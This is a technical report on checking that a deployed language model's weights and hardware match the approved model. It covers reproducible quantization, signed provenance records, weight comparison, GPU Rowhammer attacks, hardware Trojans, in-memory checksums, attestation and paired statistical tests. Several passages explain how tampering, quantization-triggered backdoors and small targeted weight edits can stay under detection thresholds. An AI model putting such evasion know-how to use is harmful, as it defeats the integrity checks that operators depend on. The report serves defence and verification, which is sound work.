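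### Repeating the conversion

Software projects have used this method for years under the name "reproducible builds". Continuous tests of one release of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, build each package twice in deliberately different environments, and for about 96% of packages the two results are identical bit for bit. Anyone can rebuild such a package to check that the released program matches its source code.

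Quantization can work the same way, but the second run has to match the first in much more than the original weights. Liu and Tsai tested this with llama.cpp, an open-source program widely used to make GGUF files. In the table, a tensor is one named array of weights, such as part of a layer. A model typically has several hundred tensors.

| What both runs must share | What it affects | What happened when it differed or was missing |
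|---|---|---|
| Recipe for each tensor | How precisely each part of the model is stored | None of one model's 23 quantized files matched; with the recipe, all 23 did |
| Importance matrix | Which weights the quantizer tries hardest to preserve | 141 of 335 tensors changed |
| Program version and compiler settings | How the program rounds | Files in three of four formats differed between two computers |
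| Processor type | Rounding in special cases | One tensor differed in each of two 8-bit files, harmlessly |
| Tokenizer, chat template and other metadata | The parts of the file that are not weights | The file's hash can change even if every weight matches |

The recipe matters because a label such as Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format, only partly describes how a model was quantized. The volunteer who made these files stored some tensors at higher precision without mentioning it on the model's page.

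The compiler setting controls whether a computer combines a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds once instead of twice. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.05 × 1.05 − 1.10. With two operations, it rounds 1.1025 to 1.10 before subtracting and gets zero, while with one it gets 0.0025. The quantizer searches for the best spacing between the available values in each block of weights, and a difference like this can make it choose a different spacing. With the combined operation switched off, both computers produced identical results in all four formats. Perplexity rose by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from zero. A proposal to switch the operation off by default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

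The importance matrix is a file of statistics that whoever quantizes the model makes by running it on sample text. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate one from the same text with the same version of the program. None of its 186 entries matched exactly, although the typical difference was about 0.006%. The publisher therefore has to supply the matrix itself, along with its hash.

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files made from four models. Using only the information on the models' pages, they matched one file. With the recipe and the right compiler setting, they matched seven on an ordinary PC processor. The eighth came from an older version of llama.cpp that adapts to the processor of the machine that compiles it, and none of their six builds reproduced it.

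These files came from a volunteer who discloses more than most. Still, the necessary weights and importance matrix were available for up to 148 of the 198 popular repositories in the survey. Only 19 listed the llama.cpp version on their pages, and none fully recorded the build environment. Volunteers could supply much of this missing information by publishing a few more lines of text.

A simpler option is for the factory to quantize the model itself. It can download the developer's full-precision files, verify the signature, run the conversion on two computers and compare the results. llama.cpp does the conversion without a GPU. The two computers should get their software and weights by separate routes. SLSA, a software security standard discussed below, warns that an attacker could compromise every rebuilder at once if they all run the same vulnerable software.

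### Repeating only part of it

A verifier who is short of time might repeat the conversion for a random sample of the file. This format groups weights into blocks of 256, so a model with seven billion weights has about 27 million blocks. The chance of finding a change is approximately:

chance of detection ≈ 1 − (1 − share of blocks checked)^(number of altered blocks)

If an attacker has added noise to every block, checking one block is enough to detect the tampering. If 100 blocks are altered, the verifier has to check about 3% of the file for a 95% chance of finding an altered block. If only four are altered, the verifier has to check 53%. Since a few well-chosen changes can reduce performance, Liu and Tsai recommend repeating the whole conversion. They propose that independent rebuilders do this and publish their results in a public log, so that ordinary users don't have to repeat the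 conversion themselves.

### A signed record of one quantization job

If nobody can reproduce the file exactly, the next best evidence is a provenance record, a signed statement of which inputs, tools and steps produced the file. The in-toto standard provides a general format for signed statements about software, and the SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) standard specifies what a statement about a build must contain. Google (2023) proposed using SLSA for models too.

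Suppose the developer's own build service quantizes the factory's model. Its record could look like this:

| Field in SLSA | Contents for this job |
|---|---|
| subject | Name and hash of the 4-bit file |
| buildType | "Quantize with llama.cpp", with a link to a full description |
| externalParameters | Format Q4_K_M, the recipe for each tensor and the name of the source model |
| resolvedDependencies | Hashes of the full-precision weights, importance matrix and llama.cpp code |
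| internalParameters | Compiler settings and processor type |
| builder | The developer's build service |
| metadata | Job number, start time and finish time |

Before installing the file, the factory makes five checks:

1. The signature on the record is valid.
2. The signer and the build service are the ones it expects.
3. The file's hash matches the subject.
4. The hash of the source weights matches the developer's signed manifest.
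5. The settings are the agreed ones.

The fourth check links the quantized file to the approved model. The fifth, which covers the job's parameters, is easy to neglect. Debian's manual page for the quantizer lists one option that removes whole layers and another that overwrites metadata. A job that used either could produce a damaged model with a truthful, correctly signed record. SLSA requires users to verify the external parameters and advises them to reject any they don't recognise.

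A record can follow the SLSA standard and still leave out something important, because SLSA makes internal parameters optional and requires only a best effort at listing dependencies, even at its highest build level. Liu and Tsai want a version of SLSA for quantization that makes the importance matrix and the build environment compulsory.

How far to trust a record also depends on who could have forged it. SLSA's build level 1 requires only that a record exist, and forging it is trivial. Level 2 requires a hosted build service that signs the record. At level 3, the service also isolates jobs from one another and prevents them from accessing the signing key. A volunteer who converts models on a home computer cannot get past level 1. Even a level 3 record can accurately describe a harmful process run by a dishonest company.

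Fine-tuning needs such a record even more than quantization does, because nobody can calculate in advance what the new weights should be. The record should include the training settings and hashes of the starting model, training data and training code. If the fine-tuner delivers an adapter, which is a small extra file, instead of a new model, the original weights keep their hash and only the adapter needs a new record.

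Few developers do any of this yet. Sun and Evans (2026), security researchers at Dell, say AI models are still outside provenance frameworks such as SLSA and in-toto. They connected existing tools into a working pipeline that could detect unverified stages and stages run out of order.

### Component inventories and the IETF draft

A component inventory, often called a bill of materials, lists what a product contains. CycloneDX has a machine-learning version that covers models and datasets, and SPDX, an international standard for software inventories, also works for AI. If a model turns out to be bad, a company with good inventories can look up which products use it. SLSA compares an inventory to the ingredient list on food, and its own rules to the hygiene standards that make the list credible. An inventory would not reveal a subtly altered weight. Liu and Tsai also found that CycloneDX does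 not require the importance matrix or build settings needed to rebuild a model.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records covering the training data, weights, quantization, deployment and each answer. The quantization record contains hashes of the source weights, the quantized file and the tool. It also gives the largest difference and the mean squared difference between the original and quantized weights in each layer, so that users can reject a file with abnormally high errors.

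The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Liu and Tsai list a second version, dated 26 August 2026, as an individual submission. It is not an IETF standard, and anyone can submit such a draft. The first version lets implementers set the error limits. Its sample record also lists a largest error of 0.0012 and a mean squared error of 0.00003, which is impossible because the mean squared error can't exceed the square of the largest error, about 0.0000014.

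### Comparing the weights

If only the metadata should have changed, users can still check the weights exactly. *llama-gguf-hash*, a tool for GGUF files, calculates a separate hash for each tensor. Correcting a tokenizer setting, for example, changes the file's hash but should leave every tensor's hash the same. Users should select the tool's SHA-256 option, because the default is a fast hash that is not designed to resist attackers.

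After quantization the tensors' hashes differ too, so the verifier has to work out how much error the format permits. Take a simple 4-bit format with 16 evenly spaced values, and a block whose weights range from −0.30 to 0.45:

spacing = (0.45 + 0.30) ÷ 15 = 0.05

largest rounding error = 0.05 ÷ 2 = 0.025

| Weight in the reference | Nearest available value | Value in the file | Difference from the reference |
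|---|---|---|---|
| 0.212 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.012 |
| −0.137 | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.013 |
| 0.068 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.018 |
| 0.318 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.082 |

The error in the last weight is more than three times the largest that rounding could cause, so something else changed it.

Real formats make the test less clear-cut. llama.cpp chooses the spacing that best preserves the important weights, which can leave others more than half a step from their original values. Some other methods round certain weights to the farther of the two neighbouring values to offset errors elsewhere. A verifier who allows for this might accept any error up to a full step, or 0.05 here, but an attacker can then choose between two values for nearly every weight.

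An attacker who controls the rounding can do real damage. If the original weights are spread evenly between the available values, rounding every weight the wrong way makes the mean squared error seven times larger. Removing one bit of precision makes the error about four times larger, so the wrongly rounded model would be about as inaccurate as one stored at 2.6 bits per weight. For a smaller loss, an attacker could reverse the rounding of only some weights. Reversing one in six would double the mean squared error, which a verifier should notice. Reversing one in a hundred would raise it by only 6%, but well-chosen reversals can do much more harm than random ones.

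A verifier who can repeat the conversion only approximately can compare the published file with their own version. In Liu and Tsai's main test, two honest conversions differed in 0.22% of the weights, mostly by tiny amounts. When they tampered with a file by moving randomly chosen weights one step, the typical change was about 20 times larger. They could reliably detect tampering that affected at least 0.02% of the weights if they knew which two build environments they were comparing. When they had to allow for five possible pairs, this threshold rose to 0.2%. An attacker could then make about two million such changes to a model with 1.5 billion weights without exceeding the threshold.

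Other changes were harder to detect. Increasing the spacing in every block by 0.5% raised perplexity by 0.29% and passed all three of Liu and Tsai's statistical checks. A 1% increase raised perplexity by 0.98%, passed two checks and was borderline on the third. Liu and Tsai consider these effects minor. They may be, but perplexity doesn't measure how many fault reports the factory would missort, and a saboteur may want a small loss like this.

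They also changed the weights for a single token so that the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Each change was small enough to pass. The same method worked on a second prompt but failed on a third. Comparing weights can therefore expose careless tampering, but a clean result doesn't rule out a skilled attacker.

### Models that change when quantized

Researchers have also built models that behave normally at full precision and misbehave only after quantization. The attacker prepares the original weights so that ordinary rounding brings out the hidden behaviour. An independent conversion would produce the same harmful file, the provenance record could be truthful, and every weight could be within its rounding limit. *Mind the Gap* (2025) demonstrated such an attack on GGUF formats. Liu and Tsai ran its code on a small model and did not get a working attack, so success may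 depend on the model and settings. The developer should still run its approval tests on both the original and the quantized file.

### Inspecting weights without a reference

Sometimes the verifier has neither the original weights nor a trustworthy record. *WIP* (Khan, Smith and Kulkarni, 2026), a draft from the University of Kansas and Sandia National Laboratories, presents a detector for one such case. It detects Weight Surgery, an attack on face recognition that alters only the network's last layer. The attack can make the network treat two people as the same person (a "merge") or stop it from recognising that two photographs show the same person (a "shatter").

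The detector compares the last layer with an earlier one that the attack leaves intact:

1. The defender runs 64 pairs of photographs of the same person and 64 pairs of different people through the suspect network.
2. For both layers, the defender records how far apart the two photographs in each pair are, and fits one bell curve to the matching pairs and another to the rest.
3. For each new pair, the detector uses these curves to calculate a score for each layer, from 0 for "same person" to 1 for "different people".
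4. If the two scores are far apart, it flags the pair.

For a merged pair, the earlier layer might score 0.98 and the last layer 0.03. The gap of 0.95 would be strong evidence of an attack.

Khan and colleagues tested 1,000 networks in which they had merged one pair of people. With the threshold set to flag one honest pair of photographs in 1,000, the detector caught 95.6% of the attacked pairs. In another 1,000 networks, each with four shattered identities, it caught 92.0%. Both percentages are shares of photograph pairs, not of networks. At this threshold, an airport that made 10,000 honest comparisons a day would get about ten false alarms.

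The detector would probably miss a slight general loss of performance, which the researchers did not test. It relies on an earlier layer being undamaged, but noise throughout the network would affect both of the layers it compares. It also learns what is normal from the suspect network, so it would accept slightly worse performance on everything as normal. Many of the extra mistakes would probably involve faces that were already hard to tell apart, where neither layer gives a confident score and the gap between their scores stays small.

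The method also works only on networks that compare pairs of inputs and have a suitable last layer, so the factory couldn't use it on its sorting model. Without a reference, the manufacturer would learn more by testing the model on its 1,000 labelled fault reports.

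## Checking the weights that are actually running

Hashes, signatures and repeated conversions only check files. When a device starts, it copies the weights from the file into memory, and the processor reads them from there for every answer. A bit can flip in memory after the software has checked the file. Someone who worked on the processor's design may also have made it use weights other than those it receives. In both cases, the file still matches its signed hash even though the answers get worse.

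### Bit flips in graphics memory

Memory chips hold each bit as electric charge in a cell. Reading one row of cells rapidly and repeatedly can make neighbouring rows leak charge until some of their bits flip, an effect called Rowhammer. A user who shares a machine with a victim can use this effect to change data they have no permission to write. Such attacks on ordinary processors are more than a decade old.

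Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, extended the attack to graphics processors. They found eight bits they could flip across four memory banks of an RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. They attacked five image models running on the card. Flipping a weight's highest exponent bit lowered accuracy from 57–80% to about 0.1%, while flips in the fraction lowered it by less than 0.1 percentage points, as expected from the number format. They reported only the worst of 50 attempts for each model and bit, so the experiment gives little idea of how often a flip lowers accuracy by a point or two.

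In *GPUBreach*, accuracy fell to 0.1% because of one altered instruction in a mathematics library stored in the memory of the same type of card. The attack left the weights untouched and changed the running time by less than 7%. Monitoring speed alone would probably have missed it, but almost any accuracy test would have caught it.

Both attacks work only when error-correcting code (ECC) is off. ECC stores one byte of check data for every 16 bytes of memory, which is enough to correct one flipped bit in that group and detect two. Three flips can look the same as one flip somewhere else, in which case the hardware "corrects" a fourth bit and uses the wrong data. On the A6000, ECC takes up about 6% of the memory, and Lin and colleagues found that it slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. Two cloud providers that rented out such cards had left ECC off by default.

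After the first attack, NVIDIA urged customers to turn ECC on (The Hacker News, 2025). That was good advice for about a year, until *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presented a far stronger attack in August 2026. With ECC off, the new attack flipped between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte on four workstation cards (the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000), compared with 16 for the 2025 attack.

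The researchers could test ECC only on their own A6000, because the company that rented them the other cards didn't let customers turn ECC on. Across four memory banks, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one that ECC silently turned into a different error. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) gives much higher totals for cards with ECC on, but those totals come from the tests with ECC off.

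Each detected error stops every program on the card and forces a reset, so an attacker who caused 94 of them would almost certainly be noticed. But Lin and colleagues could also locate the weak spots in about four days without triggering the crashes. They then used the errors to take control of the host computer. For subtle degradation, this control matters more than the bit flips, because an attacker who has it can write any weights they like instead of relying on whichever bits happen to be weak.

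The same attack produced no flips on seven other groups of cards, including the A10, L4, L40 and A30, although a different pattern of reads might work on them. The factory should therefore check exactly which card its devices use and whether anyone else can run programs on it, since the attack starts with a program on the same card.

According to OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among US researchers, NVIDIA now recommends that customers keep ECC on, restrict which parts of the host's memory the card can reach, review who shares each card, and watch for memory errors and unexpected resets. A driver update alone doesn't fix the problem. Error counts are also of limited use, because the A6000's counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand and then nearly stops.

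Most memory errors are not caused by attackers. Ko and colleagues cite 72 interruptions from uncorrectable memory errors during Meta's 54-day training run for Llama 3, or one every 18 hours. The run used 16,384 GPUs, so the rate was about one interruption per 295,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a factory device with one such GPU would average one error of this kind about every 34 years, so two in a month would deserve an investigation.

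### Chips that misread the weights

A hardware Trojan is a malicious circuit added to a chip during design or manufacture. Most research on Trojans in machine-learning chips has concerned backdoors or outright failure. Grimsholm, Westergren and colleagues built six Trojans that gradually make a model worse, and presented them in *Tiny Changes, Big Drops* at the 2026 International Symposium on Quality Electronic Design.

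The researchers used LeNet-5, a small 1990s network for reading handwritten digits, on a Zybo Z7-20 board. The board contains an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The researchers ranked the network's weights by how strongly each affects the loss, and designed the Trojans to tamper with them over time. In the worst case, accuracy on the board fell 83.6 percentage points to 15.2%. The Trojans added at most 136 lookup tables (the small blocks that make up an FPGA's circuits), or about 0.30%, and used less than 0.025 watts.

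IEEE concludes in its summary of the work that standard verification is unlikely to detect such attacks. This is convincing for a test done when the chip leaves the factory, because the damage has barely begun. A test some months later would easily catch a model that gets only 15% of its answers right. Detection is difficult in the period between, when the drift has lowered accuracy by a percentage point or two.

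LeNet-5 is too small to support general claims about the size of the loss. It has about 60,000 weights, and the factory's language model has more than 100,000 times as many. A chip for such a small network can also keep every weight in a fixed place. Hardware for a large model usually passes billions of weights through the same circuits in turn, so a Trojan would have to recognise its target weights. The experiment does show that gradual degradation in hardware is possible and that the extra circuit can be tiny.

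Studies of other designs also found little overhead. *FINN-Tro* (2026) describes six Trojan configurations in FPGA accelerators for two image tests. The most damaging one lowered accuracy from 93% to 10% on handwritten digits and from 84% to 10% on small photographs, which is no better than guessing among ten categories. Speed stayed close to normal. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor split between a model's weights and the chip. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* reports that this backdoor adds at most about 0.1% to the chip's area, although one version for the larger network VGG-16 raised power use by a few percent.

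Some of the FINN-Tro configurations interfere only with every Nth answer, and their average losses were smaller. If an affected answer is no better than a guess, interfering with one photograph in 50 would cost:

(84% − 10%) ÷ 50 ≈ 1.5 points

A designer could therefore choose the size of the loss in advance, which is very hard to do with bit flips.

A hardware Trojan can also change a model's weights without altering any file. In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2024) hid one in a commercial accelerator design, where it replaced some of the weights inside the chip. Their aim was a backdoor, but the same method could presumably substitute slightly worse weights. The model file and the software would still pass every check described so far.

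The risk depends on who controls the design. Few outsiders could add a circuit to a major chipmaker's GPU. An FPGA is more exposed because its circuit design is a file that the chip loads at power-on, and a contractor may have supplied that file. Because the design is a file, it is also easier to protect. The manufacturer can list it in the signed manifest along with the model, and any later change will alter its hash. The hash check would not detect a Trojan that the contractor added before approval.

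### Hashing the weights in memory

A device can hash its weights again while the model is running. At the speed Sigstore reported for files, hashing the factory's 3.5-gigabyte model would take about half a second, so an hourly check would use roughly 0.01% of the device's time. If someone altered the weights just after one check, the device would sort about 42 reports before the next check. A copy 1.5 points worse would make less than one extra error on those reports.

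Software often rearranges or converts the weights as it loads them, so the hash of the weights in memory may not match the hash of the file. The manufacturer should load the approved model on a clean machine with the same software and record the hash of the result. If the device recorded its own reference after loading, the weights could already be damaged, and later checks would accept them. A reference from a clean machine could have exposed the noise that the alleged sabotage at ByteDance added to T5.

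According to *GPUBreach*, integrity checks easily detect altered weights, but its attack avoids them by targeting the library code. Re-hashing the weights also misses changes to a language model's KV cache, which holds intermediate results so that the server doesn't have to process the same text again. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) examines bit flips in this cache. Since several requests can share a block, one flip could affect more than one user, and the damage would disappear when the server discarded the block.

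An attacker who controls the operating system can also give the hashing program a clean copy of the weights while the model uses a tampered one. A chip like the one Warnecke and colleagues altered would return the correct bytes when the hashing program read the weights.

### Checksums during the calculation

A checksum on each layer tests the calculation itself. Take a layer with two inputs, 4 and 5, and two outputs:

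output 1 = 2 × 4 + 1 × 5 = 13

output 2 = 0 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 15

The outputs add up to 28. Before deployment, the developer adds up the weights that apply to each input, which gives 2 + 0 = 2 for the first and 1 + 3 = 4 for the second. While the model runs, the device multiplies these totals by the inputs:

2 × 4 + 4 × 5 = 28

The two results agree. If the weight 3 has become 2, the second output is 10 and the outputs add up to 23, so the device detects that something is wrong with this layer.

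This method can catch altered weights, altered library code and defective circuits. ECC doesn't catch arithmetic errors from defective circuits, because it protects only stored data. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports simulations of faults in a GPU's circuits, in which most bit-flip errors changed more than one bit.

In principle the extra work is small. A layer with 4,096 outputs needs one additional row of weights, which means about 0.02% more multiplications, plus the additions. A related scheme, RADAR, published in 2021, keeps a short signature for each group of weights and checks the signatures as the model runs. In simulation it added less than 1% to the running time of ResNet-18 and caught, on average, 9.6 out of 10 bit flips chosen by an attacker.

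Rounding is the main weakness when the concern is small losses. If those 4,096 outputs are each about 1 in size and the device rounds them to bfloat16 before adding them up, the rounding errors alone will typically shift the total by about 0.1. Reversing the sign of a weight of 0.03 shifts it by only 0.06 when the input is 1, so the device can't distinguish that change from rounding error. A flip in the weight's highest exponent bit would be unmistakable. The device can reduce the problem by adding up the outputs before rounding, and a layer that multiplies only whole numbers has no rounding error.

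An attacker can also make two changes that cancel out, such as raising one of an input's weights by 0.1 and lowering another by 0.1, which leaves their total unchanged. Checksums therefore protect well against accidents and destructive attacks, but much less well against a careful attacker who knows how they work. Re-hashing catches the paired change, so the two methods complement each other.

### Secure boot, attestation and confidential computing

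Secure boot makes a device check signatures every time it starts. The manufacturer stores a hash of its public key in the chip's fuses, which nobody can reset. Start-up code in read-only memory uses the key to check the first program, which then checks the operating system, and so on. Signed firmware extends these checks to the built-in software of components such as the graphics card.

Secure boot catches files that someone has altered on the device's storage. It adds about seven seconds to startup for the factory's model, at the disk speed assumed earlier, and little other overhead. The chain of checks has to include the model, because if it ends at the operating system, an attacker can replace the weights and the device will still start normally. Secure boot also checks nothing after startup, and the factory may leave a device running for months.

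Flaws in the start-up code are especially serious because the code is stored in read-only memory, which nobody can rewrite. In 2018 researchers disclosed a flaw in NVIDIA's Tegra X1, the chip in the Nintendo Switch, that let anyone with physical access bypass secure boot. NVIDIA could not repair the consoles already sold.

Remote attestation lets the manufacturer check what a device has loaded. The device hashes each piece of software as it loads, and a protected part of the chip signs a report containing the hashes. The report also includes a random number that the manufacturer has just sent, so the device can't reuse an old report. This can reveal a device that is still running last year's model, even if that model's signature is valid. Signing takes almost no time, but the manufacturer has to maintain a list of acceptable hashes for every version it supports. The hashes are computed during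 loading, so they don't reflect a bit that flips an hour later.

Confidential computing isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine and from its administrators. It would suit a manufacturer that runs its model on rented servers. It could also help against Rowhammer. Lin and colleagues noted in 2025 that NVIDIA's version gives each customer whole GPUs, which prevents the GPU sharing that their attack on other users' models required. *GPUBreach* lists as unknown whether its own attack would work under confidential computing.

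Confidential computing slows most language models only slightly. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU*, measured a slowdown of less than 7% for typical requests and almost none for large models and long texts.

The protection is weaker against someone who has physical access to the server. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. On AMD processors they extracted secret keys from software running under protection. On Intel processors they extracted the keys that sign attestation reports, and showed that an attacker could use these to defeat NVIDIA's protection too. A dishonest hosting company could then send a customer a valid report about a model that it wasn't running under protection. Intel and AMD consider physical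 attacks of this kind outside the scope of their products' protection. Confidential computing is therefore useful against other tenants and remote intruders, but a customer who suspects the hosting company needs other evidence that the right model produced the answers.

### Reading back finished devices

Suppose the manufacturer is about to ship 10,000 sorting devices. It could protect them as follows:

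1. Two employees approve the release, and a hardware key that stays in the manufacturer's own office signs the complete image. The image contains the operating system, the inference software, the model and a version number.
2. The programming station at the contract factory copies the image to each device. It has no signing key, so an intruder there cannot produce a valid altered image.
3. Each device checks the chain of signatures at start-up, and checks the model's hash again as it loads the weights.
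4. An inspector takes a random sample of finished, packed devices, reads back their contents and compares the hashes with the signed manifest.

The last step is needed even if the first three work, because the contract factory usually sets the fuses as well. An intruder who controlled the programming station could store a different public key in them, and the devices would then accept the intruder's image and reject the manufacturer's. The inspector should therefore check the fuses too.

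The inspector should read the storage chip directly or start the device from trusted external software, and must not request the files through the device's own software, which could return clean copies if it has been altered. The computer used for this check should get the manifest from the manufacturer and have no connection to the programming station.

The size of the sample depends on how many altered devices the manufacturer is prepared to miss. If 1% are altered, each randomly chosen device has a 99% chance of being clean, so for a sample of n devices:

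chance of finding at least one = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

This reaches 95% at n = 299. The exact sample size needed for a batch of 10,000 is slightly smaller, because the inspector doesn't put devices back after checking them.

| Altered devices in a batch of 10,000 | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 59 |
| 100 (1%) | 294 |
| 10 (0.1%) | About 2,590 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

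Checking a sample of 300 devices at ten minutes each takes 50 hours. If all 300 are unaltered, the manufacturer can be fairly confident that fewer than 100 devices are altered, though a few dozen could still be. An attacker targeting one customer might alter only that customer's devices, and the sample would probably miss them. To detect this, the customer would have to read back the weights on its own devices.

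The sample also has to be random across the whole batch. If the inspector takes the first 300 devices and the tampering starts later, the sample will miss it. The sample should include a proportionate number of devices from each shift and programming station, and nobody at the factory should know in advance which devices the inspector will choose.

Reading back files doesn't reveal a hardware Trojan. To look for one, the inspector can run a fixed set of reports through some of the sampled devices and compare the answers with those from a trusted machine. A Trojan that interfered with every 50th answer would interfere with about 20 in a test of 1,000 reports. One that worked gradually might have no effect on the day of the test, so the manufacturer should also recall a few devices after six months in service and run the same reports again.

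## Testing for a loss of one point or less

After running the same fault reports through a device and a trusted machine, the tester has to decide whether the gap between the two scores is real. Chance or a change of GPU could produce the 1.5-point gap in the factory example. The tester's ability to distinguish a real gap from these effects depends on the number of questions in the test and how the answers are compared.

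### Comparing answers instead of scores

The common mistake is to treat the two scores as if they came from separate experiments. Suppose both models answer 6,000 questions. The reference gets 3,030 right (50.5%) and the candidate copy gets 2,970 right (49.5%). For two independent scores near 50%, the standard error of the difference is:

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 6,000) = 0.91 points

The one-point gap is about 1.1 standard errors. Two equally good models would show a gap at least that large in the same direction about 14% of the time, so the tester would probably pass the copy.

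Both models answered the same questions, so an easy set would have raised both scores. This formula wrongly allows for the possibility that one model got easier questions. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) avoids this mistake by adapting a test that the statistician McNemar published in 1947. The test counts only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

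| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference right | 2,700 | 330 (b) |
| Reference wrong | 270 (c) | 2,700 |

The letter b stands for the questions that only the reference got right, and c for those that only the candidate got right. If the models are equally accurate, each of the 600 disagreements is like a coin toss, and b should be close to 300. The test asks whether b exceeds half of b + c by more than chance would explain:

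z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c) = 60 ÷ √600 = 2.45

If the models were equally good, the probability of a result this extreme, called the p-value, would be only about 0.7%. Kübler and colleagues calculate the p-value exactly from the coin-toss probabilities, which also works when there are few disagreements. The exact value here is about 0.8%.

Treating the two scores as independent overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2 when accuracy is near 50% and disagreement is near 10%, values that Kübler and colleagues consider typical of compressed language models. The mistake is easy to make because the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used testing program, gives a separate standard error for each score.

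The test can detect only losses. Someone checking for tampering should also investigate a copy that performs significantly better than the reference, because the substitute that ByteDance staff allegedly tested for months was better than the model it replaced.

### How many questions the test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real loss of a given size. To plan a test, the tester needs the smallest loss worth detecting, d, and the disagreement rate, r, which is the share of questions that exactly one of the two models answers correctly.

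Each question gets a value of +1 if only the reference model is right, −1 if only the candidate is right, and 0 otherwise. The measured loss is the average of these values. When the loss is small, its standard error over N questions is close to √(r ÷ N), where r is the share of questions that exactly one model gets right.

To keep false alarms to 5%, the tester raises the alarm only when the measured loss exceeds 1.645 standard errors. For 80% power, the true loss has to be another 0.842 standard errors above that threshold:

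d = (1.645 + 0.842) × √(r ÷ N)

N = r × (1.645 + 0.842)² ÷ d²

With a disagreement rate of 10% and a loss of one point, a paired comparison needs about 6,200 questions. An unpaired comparison at 50% accuracy would need about 31,000 for each model.

| Disagreement rate | 2-point loss | 1.5 points | 1 point | 0.5 points | 0.3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 460 | 820 | 1,900 | 7,400 | 21,000 |
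| 5% | 770 | 1,400 | 3,100 | 12,000 | 34,000 |
| 10% | 1,500 | 2,700 | 6,200 | 25,000 | 69,000 |
| 20% | 3,100 | 5,500 | 12,000 | 49,000 | 140,000 |

Detecting a loss half as large takes four times as many questions. A given loss is also harder to detect when the two models disagree often, because the extra wrong answers are mixed in with more chance differences. The tester can reduce harmless disagreements by running both models on the same hardware and software.

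The factory's 1,000 labelled reports are too few to detect a 1.5-point loss reliably. A test on them would detect it only 44% of the time at a disagreement rate of 10%, and 68% of the time at 5%.

A larger test need not require much more labelling. If both models send a report to the same department, they are both right or both wrong, so the report does not affect the paired test. The manufacturer could therefore run 6,200 unlabelled reports, about six days' worth, through both models. Technicians would label only the reports that the models sent to different departments, perhaps 700 or 800, without knowing which model chose which department.

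The tester should decide how large a loss matters before seeing the results, and can use a few hundred questions to estimate the disagreement rate. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns against calculating statistical power from the observed gap and then using that power to argue that a ranking is true or false. It also points out that the statistics assume the questions are a random sample from a larger population. A random draw from last month's fault reports fits that assumption much better than cases picked because somebody found them memorable.

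### What the test found in real models

Kübler and colleagues tried the method on versions of Llama and Mistral language models, using six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total. For the 70-billion-weight Llama, they dropped one benchmark because of a scoring fault, which left 20,282 questions.

One experiment reran an unchanged Llama model with eight billion weights, first with the same setup, then with different serving software, then on one GPU instead of eight, and finally on an older type of GPU. Each run disagreed with the original on between 1.3% and 2.8% of questions, and the test flagged none of them. In the plain rerun, 328 of the 331 disagreements came from a set of hard mathematics problems, and four of the six benchmarks had none. A tester should therefore measure normal disagreement separately for each kind of question.

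The table shows some of the results. The KV cache is the store of intermediate results described earlier, and a negative loss means that performance improved.

| Model and change | b | c | Disagreement rate | Loss in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, rerun | 163 | 168 | 1.3% | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit version (FP8) | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit KV cache | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | 0.79 | 0.00002 |
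| Llama 8B, 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | 12.6% | 1.73 | Below 0.00001 |
| Mistral Small, 4-bit weights | 1,454 | 1,235 | 10.6% | 0.87 | 0.00001 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit KV cache | 453 | 395 | 4.2% | 0.29 | 0.025 |

The two KV-cache results matter most for tampering because those runs used the original weights and changed only a setting in the serving software. Every model file would still have matched its signed hash. Both results would also have passed under a rule of thumb that Kübler and colleagues take from Dutta and colleagues (2024), which treats losses of up to two points as negligible.

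The 0.79-point loss is beyond reasonable doubt. The 0.29-point loss is less certain than Kübler and colleagues imply in their abstract, where they write that such losses can be "confidently attributed" to real degradation. One of their three ways of combining benchmarks gave a p-value of 0.076, which is above the 5% threshold. They also tested 13 altered versions, and a 5% threshold flags about one harmless version in 20. By the formula above, a test with 20,000 questions would detect a real loss of this size only about two-thirds of the time, so 0.3 points is near the limit of what such a test can show.

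The two 8-bit versions of Llama 8B disagreed with the original about equally often, but only one was less accurate. Frequent disagreement is therefore poor evidence of lost accuracy, though it is much better evidence that something has changed. If a device is supposed to run exactly the reference model but disagrees with it on 9% of questions, when reruns disagree on 1% to 3%, something about the device is different, even if the scores match.

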